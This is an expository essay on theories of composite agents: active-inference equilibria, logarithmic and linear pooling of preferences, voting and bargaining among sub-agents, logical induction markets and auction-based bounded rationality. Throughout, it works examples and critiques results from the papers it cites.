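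### Agents with different goals

Critics, including Ngo, have often complained that active inference neglects conflict inside an agent, but it can model conflict between agents. *Free-Energy Equilibria* considers several agents that each minimise the divergence between what they expect to happen and what they prefer. As in a Nash equilibrium, the agents are in equilibrium when none can lower its own free energy by changing only its own behaviour. The paper contrasts these equilibria with what would happen if the group minimised its free energy jointly.

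The difference shows in the example of the two colleagues choosing a calendar program, where the payoffs are 2 if both move, 1 if both stay and 0 otherwise. Suppose each has a preference distribution over the four possible results, proportional to exp(βu), and chooses the probability of moving that minimises the divergence, given what the other does. At β = 4, there are two stable equilibria. In one, both almost certainly move, and each has a free energy of 0.02. In the other, each moves about 2% of the time and has a free energy of 4.0. Joint minimisation would rule out the second equilibrium, but neither colleague can reduce their free energy there by changing only their own probability of moving.

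At β = 1, the bad equilibrium disappears. Even if one colleague always stayed, the other would now move 27% of the time. The first would respond by moving 45% of the time, and so on until each moved about 80% of the time. Weak preferences make the colleagues less reliable but keep them from getting stuck in the bad equilibrium.

*A Variational Approach to Scripts* reports that when everyone in a group has similar enough generative models, the group's free-energy minimum coincides with each member's. Sharing an optimum doesn't guarantee that the group will reach it, however. In the calendar example, the colleagues have identical preferences and the same best outcome, but at β = 4 they may never reach it.

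*A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Hyland, 2026) develops these equilibria for agents that balance utility against the mental effort of departing from their prior beliefs and habits. This adds the effort of deliberation, which ordinary expected free energy leaves out, to the same framework. Hyland distinguishes independent equilibria, in which the agents randomise separately, from coarse correlated equilibria, in which they can follow a shared random signal, as drivers follow a traffic light. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no agent does better by deciding beforehand to ignore the signal.

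Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025) in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* simulated active inference agents that play repeated games. Each agent keeps separate beliefs about how likely each opponent is to cooperate and doesn't know the opponents' payoffs. Each agent's preference distribution is proportional to the exponential of its own payoffs, so its pragmatic value equals its expected utility plus a constant. It also seeks information about its opponents.

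The agents first played 500 rounds of Chicken, in which each wants to defect while the others give way. With three players, the group always settled into one defecting and two cooperating. As they settled, the sum of their expected free energies rose, although each agent was trying to reduce its own. Active inference agents therefore need not minimise their total expected free energy as a group, just as utility maximisers need not maximise total utility.

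Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then switched to the Stag Hunt, in which cooperation brings the highest payoff, but only if enough others cooperate. They ran each of the following three-player versions 50 times.

| Version of the Stag Hunt | Result |
|---|---|
| Two hunters needed | All three cooperated in every run |
| Three hunters needed | Nobody cooperated in any run |
| Three needed, lower payoff for defecting | Most runs ended without cooperation |
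| Two needed at first, then three | The group kept cooperating |

The final game in the last result was the same as in the second row, and the only difference was what the agents had learned to expect of each other. Starting with an easier task may therefore work better than a small penalty for a composite whose members can't make binding commitments. The evidence comes only from tiny groups that observe every move, and it is unclear whether larger groups would behave the same way.

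### A free energy for the whole group

Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim in *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*. They assign an energy E to every coalition (subset of the agents) and define the group's free energy as the average energy minus 1/β times the entropy of the distribution over coalitions. It is a standard result that the distribution minimising this free energy gives each coalition a probability proportional to exp(−βE). They claim that this distribution is also an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which the most any agent can gain by deviating shrinks towards zero as β grows.

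The prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, defines a coalition's energy as minus the highest total utility it can achieve. The pair can achieve 6, more than either player can alone, so as β grows the distribution concentrates on the pair, and the pair cooperates. But however large β is, either player would still gain 1 by defecting. The original proof shows that a deviation can't lower the group's average energy by much, then treats this as a limit on what the deviating agent can gain. That step is valid if everyone has the same utility function, but not in general.

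A second part of the theory measures cooperation and doesn't depend on this theorem. A coalition's Harsanyi dividend is the value it creates beyond the dividends of the smaller coalitions within it. In the prisoner's dilemma, if each player alone can be sure of only 2, the pair's dividend is 6 − 2 − 2 = 2. Each dividend is split equally among the coalition's members, and an agent's shares add up to its Shapley value, a measure of its contribution. Here each player's Shapley value is 2 + 1 = 3.

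Bouchaffra and colleagues predict that an agent's Shapley value first rises and then falls as its senses become more precise, and they report this pattern in simulations of neurons, fish and learning agents. The neural simulation doesn't test the prediction, though, because its formula for a coalition's value includes a penalty that grows with the square of precision. They added this penalty to represent overfitting and then tuned it. Without it, the value would keep rising. With the penalty and their published numbers, the formula peaks at a precision of about 3.2, not at the 0.71 they report.

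The follow-up is a better test because it uses recorded vehicle movements at Swiss roundabouts. It reports the same rise and fall. An algorithm that adjusts each agent's precision as conditions change did about as well as the best fixed setting. Engineers could use such an algorithm even if the agents are far from an equilibrium.

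## Multiplying probabilities: when joining a composite benefits every member

Active inference gives each agent a preference distribution but has no rule for combining several distributions into one. Statisticians have long combined forecasts, and their two main methods also work for preferences. Both methods give each member i a weight βᵢ, and the weights add up to one.

The linear pool averages the members' probabilities for each outcome o:

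P(o) = Σ βᵢPᵢ(o)

The logarithmic pool multiplies them, with the weights as exponents, and divides by the number Z that makes the results add up to one:

P(o) = (1/Z) Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives the example of a meteorologist with three equally trusted weather models, which put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The linear pool is 35% and the logarithmic pool is 31%. The difference is larger when one member is nearly certain. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one expert gives an outcome a 0.1% chance and another 50%. The linear pool is 25% and the logarithmic pool is about 3%.

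With only two outcomes, the logarithmic pool averages the members' log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) interprets log-odds as the strength of someone's evidence, so the pool is what a person with evidence of average strength would believe.

For preferences, the linear pool is a random ballot in which each member's chance of being drawn equals its weight. In the logarithmic pool, any member with positive weight can veto an outcome by assigning it zero probability, since the pool then does the same. Lee and colleagues also derive both pools as compromises. The logarithmic pool minimises the weighted average KL divergence of the pool from the members, and the linear pool minimises that of the members from the pool.

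### Adding utilities multiplies probabilities

The logarithmic pool links expected-utility theory to active inference. Suppose each sub-agent picks an option with probability proportional to exp(utility), as an agent with limited computation does if its β is 1 and its default gives every option equal probability. A three-line proof shows that if a composite takes a weighted average of their utilities and then chooses in the same way, its choice probabilities are the logarithmic pool of theirs.

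1. Sub-agent i has Pᵢ(o) = exp(uᵢ(o))/Zᵢ, so uᵢ(o) = ln Pᵢ(o) + ln Zᵢ.
2. The composite's utility is therefore U(o) = Σ βᵢuᵢ(o) = Σ βᵢ ln Pᵢ(o) + a constant.
3. Taking exponentials, exp(U(o)) is proportional to Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ, which is the logarithmic pool before rescaling.

So for agents that choose this way, Harsanyi's weighted sum and the logarithmic pool are the same rule. In the example of the person with a report to write, her desire to work assigned 8, 6, 0 and 1 to the four possible evenings, and her desire to rest assigned 0, 6, 10 and 1. Equal weights give the following probabilities.

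| Option | Desire to work | Desire to rest | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work all evening | 88% | 0.004% | 44% | 9% |
| Work half the evening, then rest | 12% | 2% | 7% | 66% |
| Rest all evening | 0.03% | 98% | 49% | 24% |
| Sit at the desk reading the news | 0.08% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.4% |

Under the linear pool, the whole evening usually goes to one desire or the other. Each desire alone would rarely choose to split the evening, but the logarithmic pool favours the split because each desire gives the other's favourite a probability near zero.

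The logarithmic pool also handles the loss of an option better. Suppose guests take over the sofa, so she can't rest all evening. She could drop that option from each desire's probabilities and rescale the rest before pooling, or she could pool first and then drop it and rescale. The logarithmic pool gives the split evening 88% either way. The linear pool gives it 55% if she drops the option first and 13% if she pools first. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) shows that with logarithmic pooling, the order never affects the result, and that when the weights add up to one, it also doesn't matter whether the members update on new evidence before or after pooling.

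Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the unit of each sub-agent's utility. Here the sub-agent's behaviour determines it, because tripling an agent's utilities makes its choices more predictable. But a sub-agent that chooses more consistently has more influence, whether because it cares more about the outcome or only because it has spent longer thinking about it.

It also matters that the weights add up to one. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) distinguish logarithmic pooling, which they call geometric pooling, from multiplicative pooling, which gives every member an exponent of one. If two people each choose pasta over rice 70% of the time, their logarithmic pool also chooses pasta 70% of the time, but their multiplicative pool chooses it 84% of the time, since 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84. For forecasts, Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling if the members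 share the same information and multiplicative pooling if each has private information. This criterion doesn't help choose a method for pooling preferences. When a large group shares a mild preference, multiplicative pooling makes the group's preference very strong, while logarithmic pooling keeps it mild.

Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, conclude that no single pooling rule suits every purpose. The argument for using the logarithmic pool in a theory of composite agents is that it turns a sum of utilities into an object of the same type as its parts, which meets Kulveit's first demand.

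### When a member benefits

In work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lee and colleagues ask when joining such a composite makes its members better off. In their model, an agent is a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, together with a welfare function. It benefits from joining if its expected welfare is higher under the pool than under Pᵢ.

If the welfare function can be anything, mutual benefit is easy to arrange. Suppose one person nearly always cooks rice but prefers pasta, and another nearly always cooks pasta but prefers rice. An even pool cooks each dish half the time, and both people are better off. Lee and colleagues therefore tie welfare to behaviour by setting the welfare of outcome o to ln Pᵢ(o), so an agent values most what it is most likely to choose. The change in its expected welfare is then

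Δᵢ = Σ P(o) ln Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) ln Pᵢ(o)

They call this the welfare gap and show that it also equals

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL divergence of P from Pᵢ

where H is entropy. Since the divergence is never negative, a member can gain only if the whole chooses less randomly than the member does alone.

Suppose Alice and Bob each cook for themselves and are considering cooking together. Alice makes curry on 30% of evenings, liver on one evening in 10,000 and pasta on the rest. Bob's habits are the same with curry and liver swapped. The table gives the results with equal weights.

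| | Alice alone | Bob alone | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 30% | 0.01% | 0.8% | 15% |
| Liver | 0.01% | 30% | 0.8% | 15% |
| Pasta | 69.99% | 69.99% | 98.5% | 69.99% |
| Each member's welfare | −0.61 | −0.61 | −0.43 | −1.81 |

Under the logarithmic pool, both gain 0.18. Alice's gain is her entropy (0.61) minus the pool's entropy (0.09) and the divergence (0.34). She loses most of her curry, but she gets more pasta and hardly any liver. Under the linear pool, she eats liver on 15% of evenings. Those evenings hurt her a lot, since ln 0.0001 is about −9.2.

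The gain depends on how strongly each of them avoids the other's special dish. If Alice made liver on 1% of evenings and pasta on 69%, with Bob again her mirror image, cooking together would lower each one's welfare from −0.66 to −0.72.

### Which groups can benefit

With only two outcomes, no group can make one member better off without making another worse off. If a member gives one of the outcomes probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the welfare gap simplifies to

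Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) ln(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ))

A member therefore gains only if the pool is more likely than they are to pick their favourite. But the pool's probability for each option always lies between the members' probabilities. If Alice picks pasta over rice 60% of the time and Bob does so 90% of the time, the logarithmic pool picks it 79% of the time. Alice gains 0.08 and Bob loses 0.25. If they prefer different dishes, both lose. If Alice picks pasta 20% of the time and Bob 90%, the pool picks it 60% of the time, so Alice loses 0.55 and Bob loses 0.66.

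Lee and colleagues state this theorem for two agents, but the same reasoning covers any number. Unless all members are identical, the one with the strongest preference for the dish that most members favour, or for either dish if opinion is split, always joins a group whose preference for it is weaker than their own. The theorem requires weights that add up to one. It doesn't hold in a multiplicative pool, where two people who each pick pasta 70% of the time would pick it 84% of the time together, and each would gain 0.12.

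Linear pools can't benefit every member, however many outcomes there are. A mixture of different distributions has higher entropy than its members have on average, so it is always more random than its most predictable member. By the entropy formula, that member loses by joining. Lee and colleagues explain the result in terms of the random ballot, in which a member with very different preferences can greatly harm the others if its ballot is drawn.

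This drawback comes with a property that makes linear pools attractive for forecasting. Dietrich and List cite a theorem that, when there are at least three outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that meet two conditions. If all the members share a distribution, the rule must return it, and the pooled probability of an event must depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. The second condition prevents whoever sets the agenda from changing the pooled probability of snow by adding hail to the list of outcomes.

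The logarithmic pool violates this condition, and Alice and Bob's gain depends on the violation. Separately, each makes pasta on 69.99% of evenings, but together they make it on 98.5%. If a modeller recorded each dinner only as "pasta" or "something else", Alice and Bob would have identical distributions, the pool would match them, and neither would gain. So whether a group counts as mutually beneficial can depend on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes.

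Lee and colleagues prove that, with three or more outcomes, a group of any size can benefit all its members, whatever the weights, as long as no member has all the weight. Their construction generalises the cooking example. Each member usually chooses a shared outcome, occasionally a private favourite, and almost never anyone else's favourite. The members come close to vetoing each other's favourites, so nearly all the probability moves to the shared outcome. This construction uses one more outcome than there are members, but three outcomes are enough for a larger group if some members are copies of Alice and the others are copies of Bob.

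Other agents are incompatible at any weights. Suppose three friends have different favourite dishes, and each makes their own favourite on 90% of evenings and each of the other two dishes on 5%. Each friend is indifferent between the other two dishes, so a friend gains only if the group makes that friend's favourite on more than 90% of evenings. But under a logarithmic pool with any positive weights, the group makes each dish on less than 90% of evenings, so all three friends lose.

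Lee and colleagues also show that, apart from a degenerate case, a composite can't benefit all its members if they differ only very slightly from it. But if a composite can be divided into members that all benefit, so can any composite similar enough to it.

### Dividing a member into parts

A scale-free theory should give the same answer whether we treat a member as one agent or as several. The logarithmic pool does this. Suppose we replace a member with parts whose own logarithmic pool reproduces it, and divide the member's weight among them in proportion to their weights in that pool. The overall pool doesn't change, because the parts' exponents add up to the member's original exponent.

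Suppose Alice's habits combine two desires with equal weights. Her desire for spice alone would lead her to make curry on 81% of evenings and pasta on 19%. Her desire for comfort alone would lead to curry on 4% and pasta on 96%. Either alone would very rarely lead to liver. In the pool with Bob, each desire has a weight of a quarter, and the combination of Bob and the two desires still results in pasta on 98.5% of evenings.

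| | Welfare alone | Welfare in the pool with Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.61 | −0.43 |
| Her desire for spice | −0.49 | −1.70 |
| Her desire for comfort | −0.17 | −0.15 |

Alice gains, but her desire for spice loses heavily. Lee and colleagues prove that this can happen to a member of any group in which everyone benefits, if we divide the member into parts that are different enough. If the parts are similar enough to the member, they all gain. So a theorist who finds that a merger benefits every firm involved still has to check whether it benefits the departments and employees within each firm.

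A bigger problem is that theorists can choose the parts. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent that gives every outcome some probability is a logarithmic pool of as many different sub-agents as we like, and that we can choose some of them in advance. For instance, Alice's habits are exactly an even pool of Bob's habits and those of someone who makes curry on 99.9% of evenings, but we wouldn't infer from this that Bob is a part of Alice. As with veto committees, writing an agent as a combination of sub-agents doesn't show that they exist. Lee and colleagues accept this for neural networks, saying that the components need not correspond to any particular circuit or persona.

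### Better off than what?

One can question the comparison behind the welfare gap, though Lee and colleagues don't. Alice's welfare on her own is −0.61 if she chooses at random according to her own distribution. If she instead made pasta, her favourite, every evening, her welfare would be ln 0.6999, or −0.36, which is better than the −0.43 she gets with Bob. Bob would also do better by always making his own favourite than by joining Alice.

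An agent's own distribution describes what happens when it has complete control, so joining a group can't give it an option it didn't already have. Its welfare can't exceed the logarithm of its highest probability, and an agent that always picks its favourite reaches this limit without joining a group. All the gains in the model therefore come from making the members' choices less random. Randomness lowers Alice's welfare by 0.25, and cooking with Bob raises it by 0.18.

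One of Lee and colleagues' own proofs illustrates this with an agent that benefits from pooling with a more decisive copy of itself. If Alice pools equally with a copy whose utilities are three times as large, she makes pasta on 84% of evenings and her welfare rises to −0.49, even though the copy has the same preferences and nothing to offer her.

What the theorems mean therefore depends on why the members choose at random. Expected-utility maximisers don't choose at random, so no group can benefit them in this sense. Maximisers do join groups, but usually because people can do things together that they can't do alone. The model leaves this out because it gives a member acting alone the same possible outcomes as the group.

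The members might also vary their choices because they want variety. Alice may want curry on 30% of her evenings, just as an active inference agent treats its preference distribution as a target. Expected log-probability is then the wrong measure of her welfare. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) explains that maximising it pushes an agent towards its most preferred outcome. Lee and colleagues' agents behave as if they minimise the divergence from their preferences, but the welfare gap uses expected log-probability to measure their welfare.

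If we judge them by the divergence instead, Alice scores a perfect zero alone and can only lose by joining. With Bob, her divergence is 0.34, a little better than the 0.36 she would get by making pasta every evening. *Information from coincidences* (2026) shows that the logarithmic pool is then the least bad compromise in general, because no other distribution has as low a weighted average divergence from the members. This minimum is −ln Z. For Alice and Bob, Z is 0.711, so −ln Z is 0.34.

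The same number, −ln Z, measures a benefit when the distributions are forecasts. Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that someone who reports the logarithmic pool beats the weighted average of the members' scores by −ln Z whatever the outcome, and that no other report guarantees as much. The meteorologist who reports 31% for the hurricane beats the average score of the three models by 0.17, whether or not it hits Miami. Pooling beliefs therefore guarantees a higher score than trusting a random member would earn on average, while pooling preferences by the same formula moves the members away from what they would each have chosen.

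Lee and colleagues' definition makes most sense if the randomness is a mistake. Limited agents choose in proportion to exp(βU) because they can't deliberate for longer, and Alice may make curry only because she didn't think hard enough about dinner. Her near-veto and Bob's then correct each other's mistakes. To do slightly better alone, she would have to triple her β, which would raise her welfare to −0.42. Joining Bob is worthwhile if that much extra thought would take more effort than the small difference is worth to her.

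## Voting, auctions and markets among sub-agents

Weighted sums and probability pools both require the composite to know what its sub-agents believe and want. If it has to ask them, they can gain by lying. In the evening example, an equally weighted sum gives the split evening 12 and a whole evening of rest 10, so the split evening wins. But if the desire to rest claims that half an evening off is worth 2 instead of 6, the split evening scores 8 and a whole evening of rest wins. The lie stays within the 0–10 scale, so fixing the scales in advance wouldn't prevent it. Averages of beliefs have the same weakness. If Alice thinks the chance of rain is 60% and Bob says 20%, the average is 40% when Alice reports honestly, but she can move it to 60% by reporting 100%.

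An incentive-compatible procedure removes this temptation, because each participant does best by being honest. The VCG mechanism uses payments, so the participants need money or something like it. Ngo's best-known example needs no money. One person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. If Alice cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally, she gets half of its value to her whichever piece Bob takes.

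This protects Alice, but honesty isn't always her best strategy. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and Bob eats only chocolate. If Alice knows Bob's preference, she can put slightly more than half the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the piece with more chocolate, and Alice gets almost three quarters of the cake.

### Cycles, Arrow and Gibbard

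A majority vote between two options is incentive-compatible, since voting for the option one likes less can only help it win. With three options, a voter can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. The firm described earlier has three departments that rank its projects A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, so its majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose the firm first votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C. If everyone votes honestly, A beats B and then loses to C, which is the first department's last choice. If that department votes for B in the first round instead, B wins both rounds and the department gets its second choice.

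Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other rules besides majority voting have this kind of problem. He considered rules that turn any set of members' rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive ranking for the group. He imposed two conditions on these rules.

- If every member prefers A to B, so does the group.
- Whether the group prefers A to B depends only on how each member ranks A against B, and not on where they put other options.

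The only rules that meet both conditions always copy the strict preferences of one member, the dictator. The theorem doesn't apply to weighted sums, because they use the strength of preferences as well as their order, but strength is easy to misreport. In 1973 Allan Gibbard proved that if a procedure doesn't use chance, has at least three possible results and has no dictator, then some member can sometimes gain by voting strategically. Mark Satterthwaite proved a closely related theorem soon afterwards. Gibbard's theorem also covers procedures in which the members give scores.

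A random ballot draws one member's vote and the group carries it out exactly, so nobody gains by naming anything but their favourite. Gibbard showed in 1977 that, with three or more options, random ballots are the only rules, even among those that use chance, that never reward lying about one's ranking and always pick an option if everyone ranks it first. Some members may have a higher chance of being drawn than others. However, the draw can pick an option that almost everyone hates. The simulated countries were also hardest to treat as agents under this rule.

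### A parliament of moral theories

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, add bargaining to the random ballot. A person who is unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true, an idea Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this "proportional chances voting" rather than "random dictator" because a ballot may be for a compromise that no delegate would have chosen alone.

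Two sub-agents with equal votes can both gain by compromising. Suppose each values its own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a third option at 0.8. If both vote for their favourites, each has an expected value of 0.5, but if both vote for the third option, each gets 0.8.

| | Second votes for its favourite | Second votes for the compromise |
|---|---|---|
| First votes for its favourite | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.4 |
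| First votes for the compromise | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 |

The first number in each pair is what the first sub-agent expects to get. Each sub-agent does better by voting for its own favourite whatever the other does, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma. Under the random ballot, honest voting is the best strategy for a member acting alone, so a member also gains by breaking a deal to compromise. The sub-agents can compromise only if they can bind themselves, for example by handing in their ballots together. A pair that can do this may then act as a bloc and bargain with other blocs, and Ngo expects repeated deals of this kind to build up hierarchies of coalitions.

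A small minority also has something to trade. Suppose one sub-agent has 90 votes and the other has 10, with the same utilities as before. They could agree to each give 10 votes to the compromise. The majority's expected utility would then rise from 0.9 to 0.96, and the minority's from 0.1 to 0.16.

Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should bargain as if there will be a lottery, but that the option with the most votes should actually win. This prevents an unlucky draw from making a person act on a theory she finds very unlikely. It works only for imaginary delegates, since real ones would eventually notice that there is no lottery. It also undoes the deal in the last example, because the majority's favourite still has 80 votes and wins for certain.

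Newberry and Ord's main example is Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She gives 40% credence to a theory that counts only human welfare, 30% to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals and 20% to a ban on pork. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. If she followed her most likely theory, she would eat the pie. The linguine has the highest chance of being permissible, at 50%, since the second and fourth theories allow it. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

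That seems right only if the delegates can trade across decisions, which the proposal allows. Curry is the worst option for the 40 human-welfare delegates, so no deal about this dinner alone would get them to accept a guarantee of curry. They would need a concession on something they care about more. But the more decisions the parliament considers at once, the harder it is to work out what it would do. If it takes them one at a time, it can make a series of choices that every theory considers worse than some other series. Its choices can also cycle, as the firm's did. Newberry and Ord acknowledge both problems.

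If the composite is dividing something like money, it can give each sub-agent a share instead of holding the draw. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, with each charity's share depending on the donor's credence in the theories that recommend it.

Bargaining also rewards threats. Suppose there is a fourth option that the first sub-agent values at 0.9 and the second at −1, and the first announces that it will vote for it. The second now expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 if there is no deal, so it would accept an offer worth 0.3, which it would have refused when it expected 0.5. Carrying out the threat would lower the first sub-agent's own expectation only from 0.5 to 0.45. If both sub-agents make threats like this and neither gives way, each expects −0.05. Ngo accepts that members have a reason to start from extreme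 positions to win concessions.

### Markets for beliefs

A composite can reward sub-agents for accurate beliefs once the outcome is known. In a prediction market, a share in rain pays $1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, and its price serves as the group's probability of rain. Anyone who thinks the price is too low expects to gain by buying. Suppose Alice puts the chance of rain at 90% and Bob puts it at 10%. Each has $50 and bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. Their bets balance at a price of 50 cents. If it rains, Alice ends up with $90 and Bob with $10, the same 9 to 1 ratio as their influence under Critch's rule.

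Markets can also price claims that are certain in principle but hard to work out. Probability theory doesn't allow doubt about them. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so anyone who is certain of arithmetic must be certain of the digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that can be unsure of such claims and still be reasonable. Its beliefs are the prices in a market where every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true.

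Each day, a slow process proves a few more theorems, the market sets its prices, and traders respond to them. A trader is a program that computes what to buy and sell from the history of prices. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its cash and shares, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The possible values on a given day are those under every assignment of "true" and "false" that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day without limit. A trader that makes only one lucky purchase doesn't exploit the market, because its gain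 is limited.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can run such a market by constructing one in three steps.

1. The program goes through the possible traders and gives them budgets, so that none can lose more than a fixed amount.
2. It combines their orders into those of a single trading firm. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, so could the firm.
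3. On day n, it searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The firm's total gain is then at most $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

Such prices exist because each trader's orders have to change smoothly as prices change. If a rule raises the price of whatever the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell, a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit. The program finds a close approximation to them by trying one set of prices after another.

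Smoothness also deals with the paradox posed by statements like "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today". If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell whenever it wasn't, no price would balance their orders. Smooth traders can't switch between buying and selling over an arbitrarily small difference in price, and the prices of such statements approach 50 cents as the market learns how they work.

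Many desirable properties follow from the criterion. For instance, the price of a statement must converge, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it low and selling it high. If no efficient program can predict the distant digits of π, the market eventually prices "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that a good reasoner should have. They designed the market to have only two of these, being computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten follow.

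The proof doesn't depend on the traders' motives. It covers every efficiently computable strategy, including bluffing and deliberately losing money, so it is more robust than an argument that assumes honest or self-interested sub-agents. But the guarantee concerns the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical and give only poor bounds on how long it takes to learn. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs.

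### Auctions for control

A market is less suitable for choosing actions than for making predictions. Ngo points out that someone who expects a complicated plan to happen can profit by predicting any part of it, but someone who wants it to happen has to get every part right. It therefore helps to put one sub-agent in charge of the whole plan. A market also can't settle bets on actions the composite doesn't take, because nobody finds out what they would have led to.

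*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses an auction instead. The agent faces a long series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. The bidders are programs called hypotheses. For every decision, each hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward.

1. Each bidder starts with no wealth and receives a small allowance every round. One suitable schedule gives bidder number i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n.
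2. Each bidder bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less.
3. The highest bidder wins. The agent takes the option that the winner recommends and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward.
4. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. The other bidders' wealth changes only by their allowances.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π (0 or 1). A boastful bidder recommends the digit and promises 0.9. A steady bidder recommends the guaranteed reward and promises 0.6. Each already has a wealth of 2, and the table leaves out further allowances.

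| Round | Boastful bid | Steady bid | Reward | Boastful bidder's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 (digit) | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 (digit) | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 (digit) | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 (certain) | 0.3 |

The steady bidder pays 0.6 and gets 0.6 back, so it can keep winning indefinitely. The boastful bidder has to wait until its allowance lets it bid more than 0.6 again, and it loses money on average each time it wins.

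Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent rational if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often promises a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must have tested that hypothesis, and the total by which its promises exceed the rewards the agent receives in those tests must grow without limit.

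The auction meets both conditions. It meets the first because no bidder's wealth falls below zero, so the bidders can't lose more in total than they have received in allowances, and the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance. On the schedule above, that is at most 12.3 after 1,000 rounds, or 0.012 per round, and the average keeps shrinking. It meets the second because a bidder that promises more than the winning bid must have been too poor to bid its full promise. Since its total allowance grows without limit, it can stay poor only by losing an unlimited amount in rounds that it won.

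If some option always guarantees a reward that an efficient program can calculate, an agent that meets these conditions will in the long run average at least that reward. The same holds for the average reward of an option whose results the agent can't predict. In the example, the agent learns to take the certain 0.6 over the digit, which is worth 0.5 on average. If the certain reward were 0.4, it would learn to choose the digit, provided that one of its bidders recommended the digit and promised just under 0.5.

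The theory also handles cases in which the world contains a prediction of the agent's choice. Suppose the first option gives a reward of ½, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything about its own program would know which option it was going to choose and would always prefer the other. Under the auction, the agent takes the first option nearly every time, because a bidder that recommends the second receives a reward of 0 whenever it wins the auction.

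The agent must do slightly more computation than its bidders. If it were only as fast as they are, a bidder could always recommend an option that the agent was not going to choose and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test that promise. This approach gives a general recipe for building agents but guarantees good behaviour only in the long run, whereas bounded optimality seeks the best program for a given machine.

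That run can be extremely long. On the schedule above, if bidder number 10 has won nothing and its rivals keep bidding just under 0.5, it has to wait about 3 × 10²¹ rounds before it can bid 0.5. If the allowance falls with the square root of n instead, the wait is only about 660 rounds, but the limit on the average overestimate after 1,000 rounds rises from 0.012 to 0.10. A designer therefore has to choose between shorter waits for newcomers and a tighter limit on the agent's overestimates.

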